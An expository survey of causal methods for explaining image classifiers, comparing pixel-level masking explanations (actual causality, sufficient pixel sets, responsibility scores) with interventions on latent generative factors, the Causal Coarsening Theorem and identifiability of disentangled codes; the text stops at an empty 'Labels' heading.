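# Causal tests of image classifiers: intervening on pixels or on meaningful latent factors

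## Two ways to intervene on the input of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "bicycle" or "tumour". In a causal test, an experimenter changes the picture, runs the classifier again and compares the outputs. The experimenter can change the pixels directly, for instance by painting a grey square over a wheel. Or they can change a factor, meaning a property of the pictured scene such as the colour of a dog's fur or the presence of a beard. Changing a factor requires redrawing the picture, usually with a second program called a generator.

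An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers and computes a score for each class it knows. The label is the class with the highest score. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses f_c(x) for the score of class c on image x. Its method needs only black-box access, which means the tester sends in images and reads the scores without seeing the network's weights or internal activity.

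### Why a correlation is not enough

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) uses an imagined classifier to show how an explanation can go wrong. Cars and bicycles tend to appear together in its training images, with a correlation of 0.8, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles from the bicycles themselves. Editing the cars out of its images therefore hardly changes the bicycle score. Its "bicycle" labels still correlate with the presence of cars, because the two objects tend to appear together. For a perfect bicycle detector, this correlation would be exactly 0.8, because its outputs would match the true labels. A classifier that relied on cars would also show a high correlation, so we can distinguish the two classifiers by editing out the cars but not from the correlation alone.

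Confounding occurs when a correlation between two factors makes one look influential although only the other is. The factors are often correlated because they share a common cause. Ice-cream sales and crime both rise in hot weather, but, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell remark in *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016), common sense tells us that intervening on ice-cream sales would probably not affect crime. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) gives an example with images, in which a horizontal bar makes a certain behaviour more likely. A vertical bar also predicts the behaviour, and may even predict it better, but adding or removing the vertical bar does not affect the behaviour.

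More observational data does not generally help. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that observations virtually always leave questions about interventions underdetermined. Researchers who study crime must accept this limit or find a way to run a trial, but those who study a classifier can experiment much more easily because they can run it on demand.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

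A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term, which represents everything the model leaves out. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both the chance of rain and whether the neighbours run their sprinkler, which they do only in the dry season. Rain or the sprinkler makes the floor wet, and a wet floor is slippery. The sprinkler's equation is sprinkler = f(season, noise), and the other equations have the same form.

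The do-operator replaces one equation in a causal model and leaves the others unchanged. For example, do(sprinkler = off) replaces the sprinkler's equation with "sprinkler = off", which removes the arrow from season to sprinkler in the model's graph.

Switching the sprinkler off is different from seeing that it is off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the days fall in the rainy season, when it rains with probability 0.6 and the sprinkler never runs. In the dry half, it rains with probability 0.1 and the sprinkler runs daily. If you see the sprinkler off, it must be the rainy season, so the floor is wet with probability 0.6. If you switch the sprinkler off yourself on a random day, you learn nothing about the season, so the floor is wet with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The probabilities differ because the season is a confounder that affects both the rain and the sprinkler,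 and the do-operator removes its effect on the sprinkler.

A counterfactual adds one more step because it concerns a particular case. For example, on one summer day no rain fell, the sprinkler ran and the floor was slippery. To find out whether the floor would have been slippery with the sprinkler off, Parafita and Vitrià first fit the noise terms to what happened that day, then set the sprinkler to off and recompute the other variables. There is still no rain, so the floor would have been dry. Counterfactuals about a photograph work the same way, with the noise terms fitted to that photograph.

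### From factors to pixels to output

Goyal and colleagues model an image classifier's output in two steps. Factors of the scene, such as objects, background, lighting and camera, produce the image, and the image produces the output. They call these factors "concepts". In symbols, the image is I = g(C₀, …, C_k, noise) and the output is f(I), where C₀, …, C_k are the factors, g is whatever process turns scenes into pictures, and f is the classifier. The factors affect the output only through the image.

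A tester can run f at will, but nobody has written down the function g, which describes how light, lenses and the habits of photographers produce an image.

A pixel intervention replaces the values that the scene gave to chosen pixels and reruns the classifier f on the changed image. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) represent this with a small causal model. Each pixel has a variable, which an intervention sets to 1 to keep the pixel's original value or to 0 to mask it with a filler value. The output variable equals 1 if the classifier still returns the original label.

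The tester can instead intervene on the factors that determine the image. The tester sets do(C₀ = 1), lets g generate the resulting image, and passes that image to f. Since g is unavailable, testers usually have to use a generator trained on photographs in its place. Changing one factor may also change others. In an illustration by Parafita and Vitrià, changing an object's shape also increases its scale, and a correct intervention on shape must let the scale change too. Goyal and colleagues instead assume that one concept can change while all others stay fixed. They concede that this can fail, for example when two concepts exclude each other.

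Some methods combine features of both interventions. In *OCCAM*, a language model that can read images proposes concepts ("beak", "feathers"), a second model finds the pixels that belong to each, and a third paints over them with plausible background. *OCCAM* measures a concept's contribution by how much the score of the original label drops. The intervention is still on pixels, but each edited region corresponds to a named concept. This suits anything that has an outline, but offers no obvious way to make the light softer or the animal older.

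### How a generator turns a code into an image

A generator computes an image from a code, which is a list of numbers. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a mean and a spread for each coordinate of the code, and the decoder computes an image from a code sampled with that mean and spread. Training rewards faithful reconstruction and penalises codes that stray from a standard bell curve. The penalty matters because randomly chosen codes in earlier autoencoders often decoded to meaningless pictures, as Shirvani explains in *Image Generation Models* (2026). VAE images tend to be blurry, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes to the decoder averaging training images whose codes overlap, because their mean minimises squared error.

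A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. GAN images are sharper than a VAE's, but training is unstable. A plain GAN also has no encoder, so editing an existing photograph requires first finding a noise input that reproduces it.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to an image in small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to estimate the noise in a partly noised image. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a portion of the noise it estimates. A VAE or a GAN generates an image in a single pass, while a diffusion model often needs tens to hundreds of network evaluations, according to *Vision-centric generative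 AI models* (2026). Flow models, which belong to the same family, learn a path from noise to image directly. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes flow matching, a common way to train them, as aiming for straighter paths.

None of this yet lets the tester control fur colour directly. One remedy is to train the generator with labels, so that it takes a named factor as an extra input. Goyal and colleagues do this with a conditional VAE. They switch the concept's value and hold the rest of the code fixed to get a pair of images for comparison. They also point out that the generator learned from the same confounded photographs as the classifier, so it may produce a car as well when set to "bicycle".

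The other remedy is to look for a disentangled code, in which each coordinate controls one factor and leaves the others unchanged. *L-VAE* (2025) notes that definitions of disentanglement vary and adopts one in which each coordinate learns a single source of variation. In the ideal case that Moran and Aragam describe in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), changing the "style" coordinate changes the picture's style but keeps its content.

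Codes can fall short of this in two ways that damage a causal test. If one coordinate changes fur colour, pose and background together, any of the three could explain a change in the classifier's output. And if the decoder is powerful enough to generate images without using the code, which can happen in VAEs, changing a coordinate changes neither the image nor the classifier's output. A tester might then wrongly conclude that the factor doesn't affect the classifier.

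O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, train a generator so that a few coordinates have a large effect on the classifier's output and the rest cover whatever else varies in the images. This goal differs slightly from having one factor per coordinate. In their introductory example, the classifier detects colour, so its output changes with the coordinate that learns to control colour but not with the one that controls shape.

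### One image or a whole class

Either kind of intervention can help answer a local question, such as "Why did this image get this label?", or a global one, such as "What drives the label 'bicycle'?"

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations (2026)* works locally, on one image at a time, and intervenes on pixels. When a classifier labels a brain scan "no tumour" although a tumour is present, the method looks for an approximately minimal change to the pixels that would change the label to "tumour". Parafita and Vitrià also work locally, but they intervene on factors. For example, they ask how the prediction for a woman's face without a beard would have changed if she had had one. A global answer needs many images. Goyal and colleagues average the change in output over them and call the result the causal concept effect. Russo and colleagues store the result of every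 removal in a database, which they then query class by class. Averaging can hide a factor's influence, since a factor that raises the score in half the images and lowers it in the other half can have an average effect of zero.

Confounding mostly threatens the global answers. For a single image, the pixels determine the output, and Goyal and colleagues note that nothing can be confounded because no probabilities are involved. They add an exception for methods that fill masked pixels using a model trained on data. Such a model may fill them with whatever usually accompanies the rest of the scene, which reintroduces the correlations in the data.

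### Easy to set, or few in number

The same paper describes a trade-off between the two interventions. Setting pixels only requires changing numbers, but an image can have millions of pixels, each with hundreds of possible values. There are far fewer concepts to try, but setting one requires a process that generates images.

There are far more ways to intervene on pixels than on a short list of concepts. A common input size is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. If each pixel can only be kept or masked, the number of possible masks has about 15,000 digits. Twenty concepts that can each be present or absent allow 20 single changes and about a million combinations. Pixel methods therefore group pixels, sample masks at random or search step by step instead of trying every mask. But someone has to write the list of concepts. If the classifier relies on a watermark and "watermark" is not on the list,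 testing all million combinations will not reveal this.

This trade-off is about effort, but people comparing the two methods often mix effort up with the separate questions of whether an intervention is well defined and whether a person can interpret it.

Whether it is meaningful to intervene on a pixel depends on the question. Moran and Aragam call such interventions "generally not meaningful in applications", but they have in mind questions like how a drug affects cells under a microscope. A drug changes the cells, and no single pixel registers that. Chockler and colleagues build their whole account on pixel interventions because they want to know what a classifier does with an array of numbers. For that purpose, pixel interventions are completely well defined. Covering part of an image changes no other pixel, so each can vary independently.

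Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, are less sure that pixels are always independent. They imagine two pixels coupled so that switching on the first forces the second off. This concern is reasonable for the device that produces the image, but once the image is a file, a tester can set both pixels to any value.

Unlike an intervention on pixels, an intervention on a factor is easy to understand but does not specify a single image. For the question "what if this doctor were a woman?", Goyal and colleagues would keep the clothes and position the same, but this leaves hair, height and jaw open. The generator determines those features, so the test also depends on how it renders them. *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) reports the lowest pixel error for its own method in seven of eight comparisons, but warns that sharper images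 alone do not justify a causal interpretation. One has to check in the images that the intended factor changed, that its effects followed and that everything else stayed the same.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also require that the altered image be one that could occur in the data. They compare breaking this rule to telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. Masking often breaks the rule, since few photographs contain grey squares. How much that matters depends on the question, because the classifier does give the masked image that score, but the score may be a poor guide to how the classifier treats ordinary photographs.

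Intervening on factors also does not guarantee that people can interpret the result. A named factor already has a meaning, but a latent factor, which is a coordinate of the generator's code, has no name until someone varies it, looks at the resulting images and decides what changed. Pixel results need interpretation too. A highlighted patch of fur may matter for its colour, texture or outline, and the highlighting does not show which.

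## Formal accounts of what counts as a cause: pixels or functions of pixels

Suppose an experimenter masks a dog's ear in a photograph and the classifier still returns "dog". The ear may have played no part, or the snout may have made up for its loss. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs a definition of a cause. Chockler, Kelly, Kroening and Sun define it as a set of pixels in one image. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt's *Visual Causal Feature Learning* defines it as a function of all the pixels, such as "contains a horizontal bar", which can take the same value in many images.

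### A cause as a set of pixels

The pixel account builds on the theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to determine whether one particular event caused another. The simplest test is whether the effect would have happened without the cause, but this test fails when a backup would have produced the same effect. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, so the test wrongly rules out her throw as the cause.

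Halpern's definition, as Chockler and Halpern state it, handles backups by holding some facts fixed. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. Both X = x and the outcome really happened.
2. Changing X removes the outcome, if we hold some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets condition 2.

Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause.

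Chockler and colleagues apply this to the causal model from the previous section, in which the output variable O is 1 if the classifier still returns the original label. In the version of their paper published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2026, an explanation is a set of pixels that makes O = 1 when restored to an otherwise fully masked image, provided no smaller subset does the same. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* uses the same definition under the name "minimal sufficient pixel sets".

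This definition starts from a blank image and adds pixels, whereas someone who asks why the classifier said "dog" starts from the photograph. Chockler and colleagues prove that a set of pixels is an explanation exactly when masking those pixels is an actual cause of the blank image not getting the label. The proof assumes that the classifier gives the blank image a different label from the photograph. If it labels both "dog", the only explanation is the empty set.

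That case could easily arise in medicine. If a classifier labels a blank scan "no tumour", no pixel of a healthy scan explains why that scan gets the same label. Chockler and Halpern suggest explaining "no tumour" with a net of dark grey patches from the scan, spaced so closely that the smallest tumour the classifier can recognise would not fit between them. This works because tumours look light on the scan. The same approach would not explain why a picture contains no cat, since cats come in many colours.

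Chockler and colleagues also score each pixel by its "sufficient responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel, or 0 if no explanation contains it. If the smallest explanation containing some pixel on the dog's snout has 2,000 pixels, that pixel scores 1/2,000. Each score applies to a single photograph, and *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026), which applies responsibility to classifiers of all kinds, notes that responsibility does not explain a classifier's behaviour globally. Exact explanations take too long to compute for ordinary photographs, so the team's program, ReX, approximates them.

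### A worked example with four pixels

Suppose a classifier keeps its label for a four-pixel image as long as p₁ and p₂ are both visible or p₃ and p₄ are both visible. If all four pixels start out visible, masking any one of them leaves one pair fully visible, so the label doesn't change. A tester who masks one pixel at a time finds no effect and might conclude that the classifier ignores the image.

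Testing sets of pixels gives a different picture:

| What the set does | Smallest sets that do it |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps the label when everything else is masked | {p₁, p₂}, {p₃, p₄} |
| Changes the label when the set itself is masked | {p₁, p₃}, {p₁, p₄}, {p₂, p₃}, {p₂, p₄} |
| Does both | {p₁, p₂, p₃}, {p₁, p₂, p₄}, {p₁, p₃, p₄}, {p₂, p₃, p₄} |

The two pairs in the top row are the explanations, and each pixel belongs to one of them. To change the label, a tester has to break both pairs by changing one pixel in each, so each pixel has a responsibility of 1/2.

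Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, also call a set of pixels "necessary" if masking it changes the label, and "complete" if it is both sufficient and necessary. In the example, every sufficient set shares a pixel with every necessary set. If a sufficient set and a necessary set shared no pixels, masking the necessary set would leave the sufficient set visible, and the label would not change.

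One image often has several explanations. Chockler and Halpern imagine a cat that a classifier could recognise from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. They count each pair as a separate explanation. They criticise an earlier definition by Mothilal and colleagues, under which only the combination of all these parts would count.

An older version of the pixel account defines causes one pixel at a time. In *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) call a pixel a cause if it has a "witness". This is a set of other pixels such that masking any or all of them leaves the label unchanged, but masking the whole set together with the pixel changes the label. The pixel's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the size of its smallest witness. The set {p₃} is a witness for p₁, because masking p₃ alone does not change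 the label but masking p₁ and p₃ breaks both pairs. The responsibility of p₁ is therefore again 1/2.

The 2021 and 2026 scores agree here, but they can rank pixels in opposite orders. Suppose a label requires three pixels at once. The only explanation has three pixels, so each scores 1/3 under the 2026 definition. Each scores 1 under the 2021 definition, because masking any one of them changes the label. Now suppose any one of the three pixels is enough. Each scores 1 under the 2026 definition but 1/3 under the 2021 definition, because masking a pixel changes the label only after the other two are masked. The 2026 score is therefore higher when a pixel needs fewer others to produce the label, while the 2021 score is higher when fewer others must be masked before the pixel makes a difference. The pseudocode in the 2026 paper still computes 1/(k + 1) for superpixels, although the text defines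 the newer score.

### Sufficient against what background?

Revealing more of an image can change a real classifier's label, which never happens in the four-pixel example. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph of a ladybug that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels correctly. A small set of the photograph's pixels is sufficient for "ladybug", but revealing a few more (10 according to a caption, 20 according to the main text) changes the label to "adolescent newt". Revealing the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug". The small set is sufficient only when the filler covers everything else. For classifiers like this, a sufficient set and a necessary set may have no pixel in common.

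The definition also leaves out the classifier's confidence. ResNet50 labels a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but gives the sufficient set the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the tester require a minimum share of the original confidence. The sufficient and necessary set they report for this photograph gets a confidence of about 0.76, which is higher than for the whole picture. Masking that set changes the label to "toilet seat".

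One could also require the set of pixels to produce the label against other backgrounds. Chockler and Halpern define explanations relative to a range of images and allow exceptions. To test a cat's head, one would paste it onto every image in the range and count how often the classifier returns "cat". A small head might produce that label only in the original photograph. Logic-based explanation is stricter still, requiring the set to guarantee the label whatever values the other pixels take. Chockler and colleagues reject such standards for images because, they argue, the results are much less intuitive. They point to Anchors, an existing method that works in a similar way.

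If every pixel is masked with the same filler colour, masking a pixel that already has that colour changes nothing, so no minimal set contains it and its responsibility is 0. With a black filler, the black pixels of a black cat would all score 0, even if painting them white would change the label. Kelly and Chockler generalise the filler to a function that gives each pixel its own masking value, which could come from another image. A tester can then check whether a result depends on the filler's colour.

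### Do pixels cause one another?

The theorem that links explanations to actual causes assumes that pixels are causally independent. Chockler and Halpern define this to mean that setting some pixels to any values never changes the others. They adopt the assumption because it makes explanations much easier to extract, but they warn that it "in general, is not true in practice". They point out that if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show a cat's eye.

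Chockler and Halpern's other argument uses the two coupled pixels from the previous section, an example with the same structure as the story of Suzy and Billy. Both pixels have power, but the first keeps the second dark. The label is "active" if either pixel is lit. If we cut the power to the first pixel, the second lights up and the label is still "active", just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers. The first pixel counts as a cause only if we hold the second one dark when we cut the power. Chockler and Halpern conclude that good explanations must take such structure into account, and that no current approach does.

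Chockler takes a different position in the 2026 paper with Kelly, Kroening and Sun. They argue that independence accurately describes images and is more than a convenient approximation. A classifier works on data, and covering part of the data does not change the rest, although it does disrupt correlations. They illustrate this with photographs partly covered by patches of colour. The results are valid images, and the uncovered pixels keep their values.

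The cat example does not refute this, because it shows a strong correlation between pixels, which Chockler and colleagues accept, but no causal link from one pixel to another. The cat in front of the camera is a common cause of the ear pixels and the eye pixels. If you paint over the ear in the file, the eye pixels stay the same. Even if you covered the real cat's ear with a hat, the camera would still record the eye.

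The coupled pixels are causally linked only in the device. Cutting the power to the first pixel in the device lights the second one and keeps the label. Blackening the first pixel in the saved file leaves both pixels dark and removes the label. Explanation tools edit the file, and Chockler and Halpern say these tools would name the first pixel, which is also an explanation under Halpern's full definition. So ignoring the coupling does not make the tools name the wrong pixel in this example, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what the device would have shown without power to the first pixel.

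Pixels are therefore independent when the question is what a classifier does with an array of numbers. The same argument applies to other kinds of data. A program that assesses loan applications also receives only numbers, and a tester can raise an applicant's years of employment without raising their age. Yet researchers are more cautious about data other than images. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) describes independence as true for image classification and as a reasonable approximation in other domains. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) warns that assuming independence for tables or spectra might lead to inaccurate results.

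The difference lies in what people usually want to know. Someone who asks about a loan decision often wants to know what the applicant could do differently, and no applicant can gain ten years of employment without growing older. People can ask the same sort of question about images, such as how the output would change if the tumour were smaller. Shrinking the tumour changes many pixels together, and Chockler and Halpern are right that an answer has to account for this.

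When a model fills a masked region with plausible surroundings, the filled pixels depend on the visible ones. Using a fixed colour or an unrelated image avoids this dependence.

### A cause as a function of the pixels

Suppose a classifier responds to the average brightness of an image. Each pixel contributes almost nothing to that average, which is not located in any one region. We therefore could not tell from a mask that highlights some bright pixels that the classifier responds to the average.

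Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt define a visual cause as a function of the whole image. In their view, pixels constitute a feature such as brightness rather than cause it, much as atoms constitute a table, and nobody can change the feature without changing pixels. The theory covers anything that responds to images, including people, neurons and robots. The variable T is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. Hidden variables H produce the image I, and some of them may also affect T other than through I, which would make them confounders.

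An observer who collects data learns P(T | I = i), the probability of the behaviour when image i happens to appear. An experimenter who presents image i, without touching the hidden variables, learns a different quantity:

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σₕ P(T | I = i, H = h) P(H = h)

"Man" stands for manipulation. The sum weights each hidden state h by its ordinary frequency, whereas in observational data the image is evidence about the hidden state.

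Chalupka and colleagues use these two quantities to group images. Images with the same P(T | I) form an observational class, and images with the same P(T | man(I)) form a causal class. The visual cause, C, is the function that assigns each image to its causal class.

The earlier example with the horizontal and vertical bars shows how the groupings differ. One hidden coin toss decides whether the image contains a vertical bar, and it also affects the behaviour directly. Another coin toss decides whether there is a horizontal bar, which affects the behaviour through the image. The probabilities in the paper work out as follows:

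| Image contains | Chance of the behaviour when observed | Chance when an experimenter presents the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither bar | 0 | 0.17 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Both bars | 1 | 0.83 |

There are four observational classes but only two causal classes, which differ in whether the image contains a horizontal bar. The horizontal bar is the visual cause, C. The vertical bar separates the observational classes within each causal class, and Chalupka and colleagues call whatever does this the "spurious correlate", S. They prove that C and S together contain all the information in the image about the behaviour.

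To intervene on C, the experimenter must change the image so that C takes a new value while S keeps its old one. C and S may depend on the same pixels, as when C is the average brightness and S is the presence of some shape. Sometimes no image has the required combination of values, which makes the intervention impossible.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

No experimenter can present every image, because even a black-and-white grid of 10 by 10 pixels allows about 10³⁰ of them. Observational data is easier to collect, and it partly reveals the causal classes. By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, images in the same observational class almost always belong to the same causal class. The causal grouping may merge observational classes, as it merges four into two in the example with the bars, but it does not split them.

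One experiment per observational class is then enough, so the bars example needs experiments on four images. The experimenter presents one image from each class, measures how often the behaviour follows, and assigns the result to every image in that class. A neural network can learn from these assignments to predict the effect of new images.

An exception to the theorem requires two images, i and j, that have different effects but predict the behaviour equally well. This happens only if the confounding exactly cancels the difference between their effects. To show how rare this is, Chalupka and colleagues first fix how the behaviour depends on the image and the hidden variables, and how often each hidden state occurs. These determine the causal class of every image, but the probabilities that each hidden state produces each image can still vary. "Images i and j predict the behaviour equally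 well" is a polynomial equation in these free probabilities, and some values do not satisfy it. Its solutions therefore have measure zero, so probabilities drawn at random would satisfy it with probability zero. A further step of the proof extends this to the case where the observational classes are given in advance.

The paper's appendix constructs some exceptions by tuning the probabilities by hand. In one, the probability that the behaviour is absent is 0.23 given either of two images. When an experimenter presents the images, the probabilities are 0.23 and 0.45.

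The theorem also assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and does not appear in it, and the proof assumes that the images and hidden variables have finitely many values. The bigger difficulty in practice is that the theorem rules out exact cancellation but not near cancellation. With limited data, two images that predict the behaviour almost equally well look like members of one class, even though their effects may be far apart. Chalupka and colleagues set such sampling issues aside.

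### Finding the nearest image with a different effect

Once a network has learned C, Chalupka and colleagues use it to build a "manipulator", which takes an image and a desired causal class and searches for the most similar image in that class. In practice, the search minimises a weighted sum of the distance from the original image and the error in the predicted effect. The experimenters then show the new image to the person or system under study, record the true response, add both to the training data and retrain the network. Staying close to the original makes the spurious correlate more likely to stay the same, but the manipulator does not check whether it has.

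Chalupka and colleagues tested the manipulator on images of bars with added noise. After the first round of training, almost 40% of its changes failed to alter the behaviour as intended. After twenty rounds, about 6% failed, and the manipulator had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and leave vertical ones alone. In another test, it turned handwritten digits into other digits, and 200 paid annotators judged the results in each round. As the error fell, the changes grew larger, because turning a 9 into something people read as a 0 means redrawing whole strokes.

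The manipulator connects this theory to the pixel account. If distance in the four-pixel example is the number of pixels that change between visible and masked, the images without the label that are nearest to the full image have one pixel of each pair masked. The masked pixels in these images are the four smallest necessary sets. The images with the label that are nearest to the blank image show either p₁ and p₂ or p₃ and p₄, which are the two explanations. In general, the manipulator finds sets with the fewest pixels, whereas the pixel account also accepts larger sets from which no pixel can be dropped.

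For an image classifier, however, much of the theory becomes trivial. The classifier's output depends only on the pixels, so no hidden variable can affect it by another route, and P(T | I) equals P(T | man(I)) for every image. Observational and causal classes are therefore the same, and there are no spurious correlates to separate out. The visual cause of the label "bicycle" is the property of being an image that the classifier labels "bicycle", which is correct but uninformative. A tester can find out which class an image belongs to by running the classifier, but still needs a description of what the images in a class have in common.

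### Named features and the confounders they leave out

People can supply such a description by listing features in words, such as "curved beak" or "fluid around the lung". Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, favour this approach because such features are meaningful to users and people can often change them. They note that changing one background pixel rarely matters, while changing the whole background may change the label.

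But they also show that named features, unlike pixels, allow unmeasured confounding. The tester has every pixel the classifier receives, so nothing that affects the output is missing from the data. But the tester can never be sure that a list of named features is complete. If the list omits lighting, and lighting affects the output and tends to go with a listed feature, then lighting is an unmeasured confounder and the listed feature will look influential.

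Sani and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial images of bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier whose output depends only on whether the image contains a vertical bar and whether it contains a horizontal bar. In images without a circle, a triangle appears with probability 0.12 if there is no horizontal bar and 0.55 if there is one. Triangles therefore correlate with the output although the classifier does not use them. They then left the horizontal bar off the list of features, as a user unaware of its importance might.

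They analysed the remaining features with FCI, an algorithm that tests which variables are statistically independent, both overall and among cases where certain other variables have the same value. It then rules out causal graphs that do not fit the results. Circles make triangles more likely, so if triangles influenced the output, circles should correlate with the output, but they do not. FCI correctly identified an unmeasured common cause of triangles and the output, from which the user also learns that the list is incomplete. It marked the vertical bar as a possible cause but could not rule out confounding.

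Methods that assume a complete list of features can also hide a real influence. Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the features. Sani and colleagues describe a small model in which leaving out one feature makes another's Shapley value exactly zero, even though the second feature affects the output and its correct value can be nonzero.

They also tried FCI on a real classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 239 images and seven findings from radiologists' reports. FCI identified three findings as likely causes of the classifier's output, namely collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lung. It mostly did not identify masses and nodules as causes. A pixel map could not have made these distinctions, because different conditions can affect the same part of the lung. The three findings make medical sense for pneumonia, but this is weaker evidence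 than the test with artificial shapes because nobody knows what the network relies on.

These tests are confounded because FCI uses labelled images without editing them. A tester who erases a triangle but leaves the horizontal bar will see that the output stays the same, even if nobody listed the bar as a feature. When images are edited, an unlisted feature confounds the test only if the edit changes that feature too, as when the generator set to "bicycle" also draws a car.

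## When meaningful factors can be recovered from images

Testing a classifier by intervening on latent factors requires a disentangled code. A plain VAE or GAN learns its code from unlabelled photographs, and many codes may fit the same photographs. The right code is identifiable if the data can single it out.

### Two codes for the same images

A model is identifiable if any two versions of it that produce the same distribution of data are the same, apart from differences that don't matter to the user. For learned codes, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual condition as Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j)), where Zⱼ is a learned coordinate, Z* is the list of true factors, π reorders that list, and ψⱼ is an invertible function of one variable. The code may put pose before fur colour, or measure fur colour on another scale, but each coordinate must depend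 on exactly one factor.

Suppose that pictures of dogs vary only in fur colour, z₁, and pose, z₂, and that these are independent and each follow a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). We can rotate this code by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The joint distribution of two such factors is round, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A second generator could take u₁ and u₂ as its code, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and draw the same pictures in the same proportions. No number of photographs would be enough to tell the two generators apart. But raising u₁ by 1 changes both fur colour and pose, each by 0.71. If a classifier responds only to fur colour, its score will change with both u₁ and u₂, and a tester who has labelled u₂ "pose" will wrongly conclude that pose matters.

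Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem is general, although rotation is easiest to picture with Gaussians. For any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor. With uniformly distributed factors, for example, one can transform each into a Gaussian, rotate them together, and transform the results back to uniform distributions. A method given only images cannot determine whether z or f(z) produced them, so it must get one of the two cases wrong. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), even infinite data would not help.

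The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but real images might have some structure that favours the right code, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets of simple images, using six variants of the VAE, six settings of each and 50 random seeds. They then used the true factors to score how well each model had separated them. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no measure computable without labels, such as reconstruction error, that reliably identified the good models. When settings chosen on one data set were used on another, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings only 59.3% of the time, even with the same scoring measure.

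### Restricting how factors act on pixels

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that unlabelled images are enough to recover the factors under two main conditions. First, small changes to different factors must always move the image in perpendicular directions in the space of all pixel values. Second, each factor must have a bounded range and every combination of values must be possible, though the factors may be correlated. The proof also needs some technical conditions, including one that rules out effects that appear only when several factors change together.

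Right angles alone would not exclude the rotated code, because the directions for u₁ and u₂ are also at right angles if fur colour and pose change the image equally strongly. But the rotated code fails the second condition. If fur colour and pose each range from 0 to 1, their combinations fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, so an extreme value of u₁ leaves only one possible value for u₂, and some combinations of u₁ and u₂ never occur. Two Gaussian factors have no such edges, so their rotation can't be detected this way. For independent factors without a bounded range, Simon and colleagues therefore allow at most one Gaussian.

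They present this as a challenge to the belief that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The two theorems are compatible, though, because Locatello and colleagues ruled out success on arbitrary data and the new theorem applies only to restricted data.

In tests on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, ordinary flow models fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Adding a penalty for directions that were not at right angles often made recovery almost perfect. Simon and colleagues also studied why VAEs sometimes disentangle simple images. The usual VAE encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately, which earlier work had shown to favour right angles. Replacing it with a more flexible encoder lowered a disentanglement score from 0.53 to 0.18 on rendered 3D scenes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on flat shapes.

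Named factors may not meet the first condition, that their directions be at right angles. Most people would call brighter lighting and lighter fur two properties, but they brighten the same pixels, so their directions are not at right angles. Simon and colleagues treat right angles as part of what makes something a factor, so such pairs have no guarantee of being recovered. They also say that efficiently enforcing this condition on high-dimensional data remains an open problem.

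### Labels

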